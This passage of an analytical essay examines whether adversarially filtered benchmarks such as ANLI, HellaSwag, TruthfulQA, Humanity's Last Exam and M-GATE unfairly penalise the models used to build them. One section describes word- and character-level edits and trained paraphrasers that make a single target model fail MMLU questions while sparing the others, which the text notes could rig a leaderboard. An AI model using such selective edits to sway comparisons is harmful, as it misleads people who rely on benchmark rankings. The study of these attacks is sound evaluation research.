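AFLite does seem to remove some artifacts in the data. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Large on the filtered SNLI examples and tested it on HANS, a set of inference problems on which shortcuts based on sentence structure give the wrong answer. On one of its three types, in which the hypothesis is a continuous stretch of the premise, accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 28.2% after training on all of SNLI and 19.6% after training on a random sample the same size as the filtered set. Results on other tests were mixed, with small gains and small losses. If AFLite had removed only examples that suited RoBERTa's quirks, the large gain on HANS would be hard to explain. But this result concerns the value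 of the filtered data for training. A fair test set also shouldn't put the adversary model at a special disadvantage.

### Eighteen models as adversaries

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this condition in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* by changing only the adversary. They used 18 pretrained models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, ELECTRA, BART and DeBERTa, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters. The tasks were SNLI, MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions that require common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA.

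Le Bras and colleagues filtered each dataset before splitting it into training and test parts. Phang and colleagues instead trained the tested models on unfiltered data, so that any change in the scores would come from the test examples. They ran AFLite on the training examples solely to obtain its linear classifiers, then used those classifiers and the same threshold to remove easy examples from the validation set. They did not limit how many validation examples each round could remove, and most adversaries removed more than half in the first round.

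Filtering and testing used separately fine-tuned copies of each pretrained model. The filtering copy was fine-tuned on 10% of the training data for the two inference tasks and on 5,000 examples for the others. The test copy was fine-tuned on the full training data, starting again from the pretrained model. Results were averaged over three runs of each procedure. A model tested on a set filtered "with itself" was therefore like the sibling in the worked example, and its score was not guaranteed to be zero.

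Stronger adversaries produced harder sets for nearly all models. On the unfiltered MultiNLI validation set, most models scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the large version of DeBERTa v3, the strongest model in the study, no model scored above 45% (chance is about 33%). Results on SNLI were similar. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, most models stayed far above chance, perhaps because these tasks were harder for the models to begin with, so that AFLite's weak classifiers identified fewer easy examples.

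The weakest models were a partial exception, doing slightly better on three of the tasks when the adversary was stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on the same simple shortcuts. Filtering with a weak adversary leaves in the examples that contradict those shortcuts, which other weak models also get wrong. Many of these examples drop out when the adversary is strong, because it gets them right. The formula predicts this pattern for models that share errors.

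### Why the rankings changed

The ranking of the 18 models changed with the adversary, even when Phang and colleagues excluded cases where a model was tested on a set filtered with itself. It changed most on SNLI and MultiNLI with strong adversaries. On the other two tasks, better models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order varied.

They attribute much of this to luck. Once filtering has removed most of the items that models can solve, every model scores close to chance, and a few lucky answers can move a model several places in the ranking. On MultiNLI, filtering with the strongest adversaries left all the models scoring between about 35% and 45%. Eighteen models spread evenly over ten points would be about 0.6 points apart. If such a set had 1,000 examples (an invented figure), a score of 40% would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so neighbouring models would often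 change places by luck alone.

This explanation doesn't fit the results of Phang and colleagues, who compared each model's rank on the full validation set with its rank on the set filtered with the same pretrained model. No model rose, and all but the weakest, which had little or no room to fall, dropped several places. Random reshuffling would also push the top models down, since they can't go up, but it would lift many of those near the bottom. Because none rose, the model used for filtering seems to be at a real disadvantage.

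### Examples on which people disagree

The worked example implies that a stronger adversary will leave a larger share of doubtful labels. Phang and colleagues could check this for SNLI and MultiNLI because each validation example has labels from five annotators.

| Adversary | Its accuracy on full MultiNLI (%) | Annotator agreement on the kept MultiNLI examples (%) | Annotator agreement on the kept SNLI examples (%) |
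|---|---|---|---|
| None (full validation set) | – | 88.5 | 88.1 |
| Smallest MiniBERTa | 60.2 | 87.2 | 85.8 |
| BERT-Base | 82.7 | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 89.6 | 75.4 | 75.0 |
| DeBERTa v3 Large | 90.8 | 73.2 | 73.2 |

Agreement was about 90% or higher on the examples that AFLite removed in its first round, whichever model did the filtering. The examples it removed in later rounds had nearly as much disagreement as the ones it kept.

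If agreement means the average share of the five annotators who chose the gold label, it can't fall below 60%, since a gold label needs three votes. An average of 73.2% then implies that two of the five annotators rejected the gold label on at least a third of the kept examples. Phang and colleagues point out that such an example may be mislabelled, ambiguous, or so difficult that careless people get it wrong.

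Doubtful labels can't account for the whole drop in scores. On the same reading of the figures, a typical annotator matched the gold label on about 73% of the MultiNLI examples left by the strongest filter, while the best model got 45% at most. The annotators' figure is somewhat inflated because their own votes helped decide the gold label, but 28 points is a large gap. The remaining examples seem to include many that people can judge but these models couldn't, and a good number that people disagree on.

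Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with several different adversaries at once, which might spread the disadvantage more evenly across models. This wouldn't solve the problem of annotator disagreement, because nearly every adversary they tried selected contested examples. For those, they suggest collecting more labels and asking models to predict the distribution of people's judgements, since scoring against a single majority label treats a split vote as unanimous.

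### Do failures carry over to other models?

In ANLI and AdversarialQA, people wrote each example against a particular adversary model, so testing other models on these sets shows how far the adversary's failures carry over. Phang and colleagues fine-tuned models on SNLI and MultiNLI and tested them on the three rounds of ANLI. In round 1, where the adversary was BERT-Large, about half of the models scored at chance and the stronger ones did clearly better. In rounds 2 and 3, where the adversary was RoBERTa-Large, most models scored at chance and only the largest DeBERTa models did better.

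RoBERTa-Large itself scored markedly below chance in rounds 2 and 3. Lack of skill alone can't explain this, since random guessing would get about a third of the answers right. One would expect such scores if the writers had found inputs that lead RoBERTa-Large in particular to a confident wrong answer. The writers had faced a different copy of the model, which had been trained on additional data, including earlier ANLI rounds, so the weakness survived retraining from the same pretrained model.

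On AdversarialQA, scores also tended to fall as the adversary became stronger, and Phang and colleagues saw signs that the model used as the adversary did worse than the other models. They draw no firm conclusion from these two datasets because only two of the adversaries, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, were among their 18 models. Hiring people to write a new set against each of the 18 would have been expensive, whereas filtering only takes computing time.

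Jia and Liang's results on Adversarial SQuAD are older and less direct evidence. On AddOneSent, the version that adds a randomly chosen sentence, average F1 fell by about 32 points for the four systems they had used in development and by about 28 for the twelve others. The weakness was therefore common among the reading systems of 2016 and 2017. The extra four points may mean that their rules suited the development systems a little better, but several of the twelve lost just as much. The two versions of the Mnemonic Reader system lost only about 23 points.

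AddSent, which picks the most damaging sentence for each system, lowered the average score by another 12 points for the four systems and 10 for the twelve. Neither set of scores shows whether a sentence chosen to fool one system would also fool another, because AddOneSent picks sentences at random and AddSent tests each system only on the sentences picked for it.

### Edits that make one model fail and spare the others

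The attempts by Dubrovsky and colleagues to lower one model's accuracy on MMLU without affecting others provide a more direct measurement. Someone could use such edits to manipulate a leaderboard. If $M_t$ is the target model, $M_1, \dots, M_k$ are the reference models, $Q$ is a question, $Q'$ its edited version and $y$ the correct option, an edit is selective when

$$M_t(Q) = y, \quad M_t(Q') \ne y, \quad \text{and} \quad M_i(Q) = M_i(Q') = y \ \text{ for every } i.$$

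Dubrovsky and colleagues used each of the three models in turn as the target, with the other two as references. After trying many attacks on the 285 questions, they concentrated on BAE, which replaces words with alternatives generated by BERT, and DeepWordBug, which changes individual characters. They ran each attack first in its ordinary form, which uses only the target's answers, and then with an added constraint that accepts an edit only if the target gets the edited question wrong and both references get it right.

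The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. Before any edits, Qwen2-7B scored 74%, Llama-3.1-8B 69% and Mistral-7B 59%.

| Target | Attack | Target, ordinary attack | Other two models, ordinary attack | Target, with constraint | Other two models, with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | BAE | −12 | −6 and −5 | −13 | 0 and +2 |
| Mistral-7B | DeepWordBug | −12 | −2 and −4 | −12 | +1 and 0 |
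| Qwen2-7B | BAE | −22 | −8 and −9 | −27 | −8 and not comparable |
| Qwen2-7B | DeepWordBug | −15 | −4 and −5 | not comparable | not comparable |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BAE | −16 | −6 and −5 | not comparable | not comparable |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DeepWordBug | −8 | −1 and 0 | −6 | 0 and +1 |

In Dubrovsky and colleagues' table, the ordinary attacks cost the target 6 to 14 points more than the other models in all twelve comparisons. This contradicts their text, where they call these attacks only weakly selective and write that the gap rarely exceeded 5 points. On average, the other models lost about 40% as much as the target with BAE and about a quarter as much with DeepWordBug.

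Even without the constraint, this can change the ranking. Qwen2-7B scored highest of the three on the original questions, but on the versions BAE had edited to make it answer wrongly, Llama-3.1-8B led by 60% to 52%.

In the three rows with complete results, the constraint reduced the other models' losses to zero or turned them into small gains, while the target lost about as much as before. The search had rejected any edit that made a reference model fail, so the references' good scores are as much a product of selection as A's zero in the worked example. They therefore don't show that the edits would leave other models' scores intact in general. Finding out whether the edits exploit a weakness peculiar to the target would require testing a fourth model that had no part in the search.

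The cells marked "not comparable" cover only college chemistry questions, but most of their published changes are relative to each model's accuracy on all 285 questions. If chemistry was harder for the models than the other subjects, their scores would have been lower even without an attack. The 285 questions cover 57 subjects, an average of five each, and accuracies such as 32% can't come from five questions, so the chemistry results probably use a different part of MMLU. Mistral-7B also lost 8 points in the BAE attack on Qwen2-7B, even though a constraint should normally have prevented any loss.

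With 285 questions, one percentage point is about three questions, and an accuracy of 74% has a standard error of about 2.6 points. A gap of 13 or 14 points between Qwen2-7B and the other models is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. The gaps of 6 or 7 points when BAE targeted Mistral-7B are much less certain, and a change of one or two points means little. The results are also weak evidence that Qwen models are especially vulnerable. Qwen2-7B started with more correct answers to lose, although it still lost a larger share of them under the ordinary BAE attack, about 30% of its original score, compared with 23% for Llama-3.1-8B and 20% for Mistral-7B. Testing one model from each developer isn't enough to establish whether such a difference applies to the whole family.

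The constraint may also filter out some edits that change which option is correct, because a capable reference model may switch to the new answer, and the search will then reject the edit. If two models still choose the original option, that is some evidence that it remains correct, though both may have failed to adjust to the change.

Dubrovsky and colleagues also tested two models from the same family. They attacked Qwen2-7B with BAE under the constraint, this time with the smaller Qwen2-1.5B as the reference. The larger model fell from 74% to 58%, while the smaller one rose from 58% to 62% and overtook it. Models from the same family may share many errors, but a search can still find questions on which they differ.

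In a further experiment, they used a language model to paraphrase whole questions. Choosing among its paraphrases lowered the accuracy of the target model, Qwen2.5-7B, by 6 points, but Mistral-7B lost 4 points and Llama-3.1-8B lost 5, so the effect was barely selective. They then trained the paraphrasing model to prefer versions that hurt only the target. After two cycles of the more effective training method, the target had lost 9 points, Mistral 1 and Llama 4. Repeated selection was therefore needed to make the paraphrases hurt the target much more than the other models.

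### How often one family fails alone

A search that tries many edits may find weaknesses that seldom matter on ordinary questions. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, provide a useful comparison. They ran 30 models, most of them from 2024, on 35,550 questions from six existing benchmarks, without choosing questions on which any of these models failed. (One of the six, HellaSwag, had gone through adversarial filtering years earlier, against older models.)

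Their method, EIP, estimates the difficulty of questions and the competence of models together. A question's difficulty depends on which models fail it:

$$\pi_q \propto \sum_{m \,\in\, \text{Fail}(q)} \frac{\pi_m}{F(m)}$$

Here $\pi_m$ is the competence score of model $m$ and $F(m)$ is the number of questions it got wrong. A question's difficulty therefore rises much more when a strong model that rarely errs gets it wrong than when a weak one does.

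Zhang and colleagues worried that a weakness shared by one family of models could make a question look harder than it is. They called a question "family-dominated" if one family accounted for more than 90% of this weighted sum and at least two models in that family had failed it. Only 246 of the 35,550 questions, or 0.69%, met the definition. Qwen models dominated 232 of them, Llama models 13 and Phi models one. None of the 246 was among the 1,000 hardest questions. Qwen's count may be high partly because ten of the 30 models belong to that family.

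The rarity of family-dominated questions is consistent with the evidence that sets built against a model put it at a special disadvantage. A question counts as family-dominated only if almost every model outside the family gets it right. Suppose 20 outside models each had a 10% chance of failing a question, independently of one another. The chance that none of them failed would be $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. With a 20% chance of failure, it would be about 1%. So even a question that a whole family reliably fails will seldom count as dominated by that family.

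For example, Zhang and colleagues examined a question that fifteen models got wrong, seven of them Qwen models. Those seven contributed only about 35% of the question's difficulty, while GPT-4o alone contributed 33% because it was a strong model with few errors. One failure by such a model is enough to keep a question off the list, however many models from one family also fail it.

The count does limit how much of the effect can come from questions that one model family gets wrong and almost no others do. Qwen2.5-7B got 14,699 of the questions wrong, so the 232 questions dominated by Qwen could make up at most 1.6% of a test set built from all those errors. Most of the set would be questions that were also difficult for some other families.

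Much less overlap can still distort a comparison. In the worked example, the unrelated model also failed 120 of the 200 items that A got wrong, yet the two models' scores on those items differed by 40 points. Counting dominated questions can't detect this kind of overlap. To detect it, researchers would have to count how many questions both models in each pair got right, and compare the counts for siblings with those for unrelated models of similar accuracy.

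## Can such a set compare other models, or later ones?

Researchers still rank new models on adversarial sets long after the adversary model has gone out of date, and they treat a rising score as progress. A model that shares many of the adversary's errors gets a score that is too low. A later model may do well for reasons unrelated to the skill the set is meant to test, for example because it detects artifacts that the adversary missed.

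### SWAG and its replacement

Zellers and colleagues published SWAG in 2018. Each question describes the start of a scene and offers four endings, one real and three written by a language model. The researchers trained classifiers to spot the machine-written endings and replaced the ones the classifiers spotted easily. People answered 88% of the questions correctly, while the best model the researchers tested got about 59%. Later that year BERT scored 86%, roughly level with a human expert.

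In *HellaSwag* (2019), Zellers and colleagues showed that BERT's success on SWAG wasn't mainly due to common sense. A BERT model fine-tuned on SWAG still chose the right ending about three times in four when they hid the start of the scene. BERT could detect a style in the machine-written endings that the weaker classifiers of 2018 had missed. So they rebuilt the dataset with a better text generator and used BERT as the filter. People scored above 95% on the new version, and the best models scored below 48%. By 2023, GPT-4 had reached 95.3%.

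A filter can remove only the artifacts that the adversary can use. GPT-5.6 could still answer about half of Ovcharov's filtered law questions without seeing the question text. A high score from a later, stronger model may therefore reflect skill or cues that the filter left behind.

### ANLI after its adversaries

Scores on ANLI, the inference dataset that people wrote to fool BERT and RoBERTa, depend heavily on whether a model was trained on ANLI's own training data. Nie and colleagues reported results for a RoBERTa-Large model trained on that data, while OpenAI tested GPT-3 in 2020 with a few examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters on older datasets such as SNLI and MultiNLI, then tested them on ANLI, where guessing would score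 about 33%.

| Model | Trained on ANLI? | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large (2020) | yes | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | no | 36.8 | 34.0 | 40.2 |
| Best result from Gupta and colleagues (2023) | no | 66.0 | 53.5 | 49.6 |

RoBERTa did better than the 2023 models in round 1, where BERT was the adversary. It did worse in rounds 2 and 3, where RoBERTa was the adversary, even though it had trained on ANLI and they hadn't. The newer models were up to 30 times larger, which could explain their lead. But Nie and colleagues also tested XLNet, which is about RoBERTa's size and was trained on the same data. XLNet scored lower than RoBERTa in round 1 and higher in rounds 2 and 3. Size can't explain that reversal, but a disadvantage specific to the adversary can.

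ANLI was still hard in 2023 for models that weren't used to build it. The best scores in Gupta and colleagues' tests were 26, 39 and 43 points below the same models' scores on ordinary test data. In 2021, Phang and colleagues had found that most models scored at chance in the last two rounds, so models had improved, but not much. Such comparisons are harder with instruction-tuned models, because developers often train them on many public datasets. For example, Google included ANLI in Flan-T5's training data.

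### Filtered and unfiltered questions in one benchmark

*TruthfulQA* (2021), by Lin, Hilton and Evans, allows a cleaner comparison. Its 817 questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, each invite a common misconception. The researchers tried their first questions on the largest version of GPT-3 and dropped the ones it consistently answered correctly, which left 437 "filtered" questions. They then wrote 380 "unfiltered" questions without testing them on the model.

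Let $u$ be a model's score on the unfiltered questions and $f$ its score on the filtered ones. The special penalty for the target model $t$, compared with some other model $o$, is

$$\Delta = (u_t - f_t) - (u_o - f_o).$$

If filtering had only selected harder questions, both models would lose about the same amount and $\Delta$ would be close to zero. A positive $\Delta$ means filtering hurt the target model more. The calculation probably understates this extra loss, because Lin and colleagues had already learned what kind of question GPT-3 gets wrong when they wrote the unfiltered questions.

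This matters for their best-known finding, that larger models were less truthful. The largest GPT-3 model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. It was the only model used to filter the questions, so selection alone could have made it score below the smaller GPT-3 models. However, Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in a family they hadn't used as a filter. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was 17% less truthful than a model in the same family with 125 million. Selection against GPT-3 is unlikely to explain the whole gap, although GPT-J was trained on similar web text and may have acquired the same misconceptions.

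### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), released in January 2025, is a set of difficult academic questions. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) explain that they wanted a harder test because leading models had passed 90% on popular benchmarks such as MMLU. Contributors had to try each question on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1. A question with a short exact answer went to human reviewers only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Out of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions passed this screening. After two rounds of review the organizers kept 2,700 for the public set, and later cut these to 2,500 by removing searchable questions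 and acting on readers' feedback, according to Scale AI.

At launch, the highest score among the five models was o1's 8.3%, as Live Science reported in *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), and GPT-4o scored about 3%. Both models had been used to filter out questions they could answer, so their scores would have been close to zero however good they were at expert questions. They weren't exactly zero because a model can guess, or give a different answer when asked again.

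Models that weren't used to filter the questions also did badly. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) lists scores on the questions without images as of April 1, 2025: 8.6% for DeepSeek-R1, 5.5% for Llama 3.2 90B, 4.0% for Claude 3 Opus and 3.8% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. These can be compared only roughly with the launch scores, which cover the full set. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that people often mix up the two versions. GPT-4o scored below Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which would fit with filter models having a special disadvantage, but a gap of one point is too small to establish it. Nearly every model of that generation scored below 10%. When several leading models all get a question wrong, their contemporaries usually will too, so the filter also lowered the scores of models that weren't part of it.

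The best score on the text-only questions was 13.4% in early 2025, 18.6% on April 1 of that year, and 61.4% in September 2026. Live Science reports that the record in February 2026 was 48.4%, held by Gemini 3 Deep Think, and that human experts score around 90% in their own fields.

Some of this rise also came from how the questions were selected. They were chosen because o1 failed them, so a new model no better than o1, but with somewhat different errors, would have scored higher than o1. This can explain a few points at the start, but not a score of 61%. Because selection made the starting score too low, the rise exaggerates how much models improved on expert questions in general.

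The recent scores have a different problem, because developers use benchmarks to tune their models for leaderboards (University of Sydney, 2026). The same article quotes HLE's creators, who say that high accuracy would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research on its own.

### Filtering with all the models at once

Questions can be selected using the results of many models rather than a few. In *ActuBench*, Schmidt (2026) generated 200 multiple-choice questions on actuarial science, kept the 100 with the lowest average accuracy across the 50 models he was evaluating, and then ranked the same models on those 100. Each model had only a small influence on the average, so none had much of a special disadvantage.

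Four models scored 98% on the resulting test, so it wasn't hard. The easiest question that Schmidt kept had an average accuracy of 94.1%, so nearly every model must have solved the ones he dropped. Selection can raise the proportion of hard questions only if the pool already contains some.

This method introduces a milder bias. A question that only one model gets wrong is likely to be dropped, because average accuracy on it stays high, while a question that most models get wrong is kept. A model's score on the final set therefore counts the errors it shares with the majority but leaves out many of its unusual ones. The effect would be hard to detect here, because a score of around 90% on 100 questions is uncertain by about 6 points in either direction.

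### How much selection lowers a score

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) includes enough detail to measure the effect of selection. In one of its tasks, a model judges whether a sentence has a grammatical error. The task covers 30 languages, with 50 correct and 50 incorrect sentences in each. Professional linguists wrote the sentences to trick a panel of five models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.1. A sentence was supposed to qualify only if at least two of the five misjudged it.

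Two other linguists then checked each sentence without knowing which models it had tricked, and either could reject it. About 83% passed. From these, Burkert and colleagues chose mainly those that had tricked the most panel models. They kept flagship models off the panel so that the set wouldn't be fitted to the weaknesses of the models competing for first place, but used Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to break ties.

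They score models by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 if every answer is right, 0 for chance and −1 if every answer is wrong. The first two columns of the table show how likely a valid sentence was to be selected. The other columns show how models did on the selected sentences.

| Panel models tricked | Sentences selected (%) | Median model's MCC | Claude Fable 5's MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
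| 0 | 9 | – | – |
| 1 | 33 | – | – |
| 2 | 62 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 81 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| 4 or 5 | 95 | −0.35 | −0.05 |

Some sentences seem to have been selected despite falling below the two-model threshold. The scores are also only a rough guide, since the hardest group contains more incorrect sentences than correct ones.

No Anthropic model was used in the selection, but Claude Fable 5 still dropped to about chance on the sentences that had tricked four or five panel models. Much of the difficulty therefore carries over between developers. Wrong labels could also contribute to the drop, because the linguists were paid only for sentences that tricked the panel and so had a reason to submit doubtful ones. The check by two colleagues makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

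To see how models do on easier material, Burkert and colleagues tested five configurations on 541 valid sentences that they hadn't selected.

| Model | MCC on the 541 unselected sentences | MCC on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.5 (high reasoning effort) | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | −0.16 |

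An MCC of 0.36 means that the two leading models judged about 68% of the benchmark sentences correctly. Of the 53 models tested, 29 scored at or below chance. The results on the unselected sentences show that a model can score this low and still recognize grammatical errors.

However, the 541 sentences include only those that at most one panel model got wrong, although Burkert and colleagues describe them as having no adversarial selection. The sample is therefore easier than a random draw from the linguists' valid sentences. A model's score on a random draw would probably lie between the two columns.

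The two sets also compare models differently. Claude Fable 5 scores well above GPT-5.5 on the benchmark, but the two are level on the easier sentences. Both score close to the maximum on the easier set, which may leave too little room for a real difference to show. Alternatively, the selection may have lowered GPT-5.5's benchmark score more, since an OpenAI model was on the panel.

Burkert and colleagues tested the second possibility with much the same subtraction as for TruthfulQA. For each developer on the panel, they kept only the sentences that at least two of the other four panel models had got wrong. They then compared the gain of that developer's models on this subset with the gain of all other developers' models. The extra gain in MCC was 0.11 for Meta, 0.07 each for DeepSeek and xAI, 0.02 for Google and −0.01 for OpenAI. Selection against GPT-4o therefore doesn't seem to explain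 GPT-5.5's lower score.

The figure for xAI is especially relevant to later models. Grok 4.1 Fast, the panel member, isn't in the ranking, so the whole effect comes from two of its relatives, Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3. They were disadvantaged even though they weren't used in the selection. OpenAI's figure is less informative about close relatives of its panel member, GPT-4o. It averages 23 configurations, most of them newer than GPT-4o, so a penalty specific to GPT-4o would hardly affect it. GPT-4o itself is near the bottom of the ranking with −0.24.

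Panel membership doesn't reliably predict a model's rank. Gemini 3 Flash was on the panel and still scored 0.23, one of the best results. It was the strongest of the five panel models, and fewer sentences depended on its errors. Without it, 2,405 of the 3,000 sentences would still have qualified, compared with 2,196 without Llama 4 Maverick. Qwen3 235B had the lowest score, −0.34, although its developer had no model on the panel.

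### Should benchmarks be adversarial at all?

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argued that adversarial collection is the wrong way to fix benchmarks. They agreed that ordinary benchmarks were failing, because unreliable systems scored so high that better ones had no room to show an improvement, but they wanted larger and better-designed datasets with more reliable labels. Building a test from a model's errors guarantees a low score, but it can obscure which ability the test measures. It also tends to leave out whatever that model already does well. If the model handles negation correctly, the test will contain few questions about negation, and a later model that is bad at negation will lose almost nothing. M-GATE shows how strong this effect can be, since its selection left out 91% of the valid sentences that had tricked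 no panel model.

Dynabench, a platform that Kiela and colleagues introduced in 2021, keeps adding adversarial rounds against newer models, as Nie and colleagues did three times for ANLI, so no single model has to remain the adversary for long. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) describes the target as "a moving goalpost", which avoids the rapid saturation of fixed benchmarks. But scores from different rounds come from different tests, so measuring progress requires running the old models on the new questions.

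Declerck and colleagues also warn that the examples depend on the model people were writing against, and may overweight rare events and concentrate on a few of that model's properties. At the time, most Dynabench tasks had no figure for human performance. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or unfair questions.

Repeating the process may also stop helping. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyses a mathematical model in which data collection and training alternate. It proves that performance improves at first but can stall after only three rounds, and that noisy labels worsen the problem. A more complicated design, in which some rounds build on several earlier ones, guarantees more progress but takes much more work. The result shows that a stall is possible under the paper's assumptions, but not that every project will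 stall.

Bowman (2022) raised a different problem in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, which is that researchers often cite an old model's failures as though they applied to current ones. His main example was Jia and Liang's paper on Adversarial SQuAD, which tested systems from before BERT. Later results support him. On AddOneSent, the version of the dataset that doesn't depend on any model's answers, those systems averaged an F1 of about 47. The best model that Gupta and colleagues tested in 2023 scored 85.0, close to the human score of 89.2.

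In M-GATE, a newer example, Burkert and colleagues tried 133 new items for a separate translation task. They based the items on suspected weaknesses, some of them taken from papers published in 2024 and 2025, and had a model translate each item into another language and back. The model preserved numbers, dates, idioms and several other supposed difficulties almost entirely. Its most consistent failure was losing track of who did what when a passage mentioned two people of the same gender.

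Gupta and colleagues argued that the challenges these tests pose still matter, but they accepted part of the criticism that the tests had become irrelevant. In 14 common pairings of training data with test data from another source, at least one model scored above 90% on the ordinary test and no more than 3 points lower on the other, so they advised against using those pairings to study robustness. Other test sets remained difficult, including ANLI and a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words and may or may not be paraphrases, on which the best model scored only 50.9%.

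Their evidence from tests that don't depend on an adversary is easier to interpret. They fine-tuned models to recognize duplicate questions, then tested them on 53 groups of simple examples, each checking one basic ability, such as handling synonyms or negation. All the models scored above 89% on the ordinary test, but each scored at least 95% on fewer than 45% of the groups. Larger models generally did better, but the improvement levelled off.

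They also ran Flan-T5, with 11 billion parameters, on the contrast sets that Gardner and colleagues published in 2020. Because those sets weren't chosen to defeat any model, the old and new results can be compared without correcting for an adversary. Consistency rose substantially on four datasets, including Quoref and IMDb. On others, such as DROP and BoolQ, Flan-T5 scored higher on ordinary accuracy without a matching gain in consistency. This is more striking because Flan-T5 had already been trained on the original datasets.

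All these models date from 2023 or earlier and have at most 13 billion parameters. Citing their score of 49.6% on the third round of ANLI as a limit of today's models would repeat the mistake that Bowman described.

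## What does a little fine-tuning on the diagnostic set reveal?

To tell whether a failure on a diagnostic set comes from the training data or from the model itself, Liu and colleagues proposed fine-tuning the model on a few examples from the set and then testing it again. They called this inoculation, comparing it to exposing a patient to a small amount of a pathogen. (*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a different technique, in which developers bring out a trait during training so that the model shows less of it later.)

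### The procedure and its three outcomes

Inoculation has four steps:

1. Researchers train a model on the original dataset and measure its score on the original and diagnostic test sets. The difference is the performance gap.
2. They continue training the model on a small number of diagnostic examples that are not in the test set. They repeat this with different numbers of examples, up to 1,000, and each smaller sample is part of the larger ones.
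3. After each pass through these examples, they check the model on the original development set. They stop when its score there has not improved for five passes.
4. They test the model on both test sets again.

Using the original development set in step 3 keeps the model from seeing extra diagnostic examples and shows whether it is forgetting its original task.

Let $O_0$ and $D_0$ be the original and diagnostic scores before inoculation, and $O_1$ and $D_1$ the scores afterwards. Then

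$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{D_1 - D_0}{O_0 - D_0}.$$

Suppose a model scores 80% on the original test and 50% on the diagnostic one, and inoculation changes these scores to 79% and 77%. The model has gained 27 of the 30 points, closing 90% of the gap, and has lost one point on the original test. If the scores had instead ended at 65% and 80%, the model would have closed the whole gap but lost 15 points on the original test. The share of the gap closed is therefore informative only alongside the change in the original score.

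Liu and colleagues describe three clear outcomes, although results can also fall between them:

- The gap closes and the original score stays high. They conclude that the original training data had a blind spot and that the diagnostic set has not exposed a weakness in the model.
- Neither score changes. They conclude that the model has a fundamental weakness, since it could not adapt even after seeing examples.
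- The original score falls, whether or not the diagnostic score rises. They suggest that the two datasets conflict, for example because they have different proportions of each label or because only one of them contains a certain artifact.

### The NLI stress tests

Five of the six diagnostic sets that Liu and colleagues studied come from *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018). Naik and colleagues first sorted errors that Nie and Bansal's 2017 model made on MultiNLI. In the largest category with a clear cause, 29% of the errors, the premise and hypothesis shared either many words or very few. They then wrote rules to generate many examples of six types of difficulty.

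Three of the tests add a phrase that is always true, such as "and true is true", to one of the sentences. This changes how many words the two sentences share without changing whether the premise entails the hypothesis. The table shows the accuracy of Nie and Bansal's model and of a simpler BiLSTM baseline.

| Test | How Naik and colleagues made it | Nie and Bansal's model (%) | BiLSTM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
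| Original MultiNLI | – | 74.2 | 70.2 |
| Word overlap | add "and true is true" to the hypothesis | 47.2 | 57.0 |
| Negation | add "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | 39.5 | 51.4 |
| Length mismatch | add "and true is true" to the premise five times | 48.2 | 49.7 |
| Spelling errors | swap two letters in a word of the hypothesis, or replace one with its neighbour on the keyboard | 51.1 | 65.0 |
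| Numerical reasoning | change the numbers in sentences from algebra problems, or add "more than" or "less than" | 21.2 | 31.3 |
| Antonymy | replace a word with its opposite | 15.1 | 13.2 |

Nie and Bansal's model had the best original score of the six models tested but the lowest score on four of the six stress tests. Naik and colleagues chose which difficulties to test based on this model's errors, so its low scores may be a mild form of the disadvantage that adversary models face. The tests are less closely tied to the model than in ANLI, because Naik and colleagues applied their rules without checking which examples the model got wrong.

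The negation test seems to measure how models react to extra words in the hypothesis, rather than how they handle negation. If the word "not" had misled the models, they should have answered "contradiction" more often, but they answered "neutral" more often instead.

### Which gaps closed

Liu and colleagues inoculated ESIM and decomposable attention, two NLI models from 2016 and 2017 that match words in the premise with words in the hypothesis. For Adversarial SQuAD, they used BiDAF and a newer reading model, QANet.

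| Diagnostic set | Share of the gap closed | Original score |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | over 90% (ESIM, 100 examples) | stays high |
| Negation | over 90% (ESIM, 100 examples) | stays high |
| Spelling errors | little | unchanged |
| Length mismatch | little | unchanged |
| Numerical reasoning | all (ESIM, 100 examples; decomposable attention, 750) | falls substantially |
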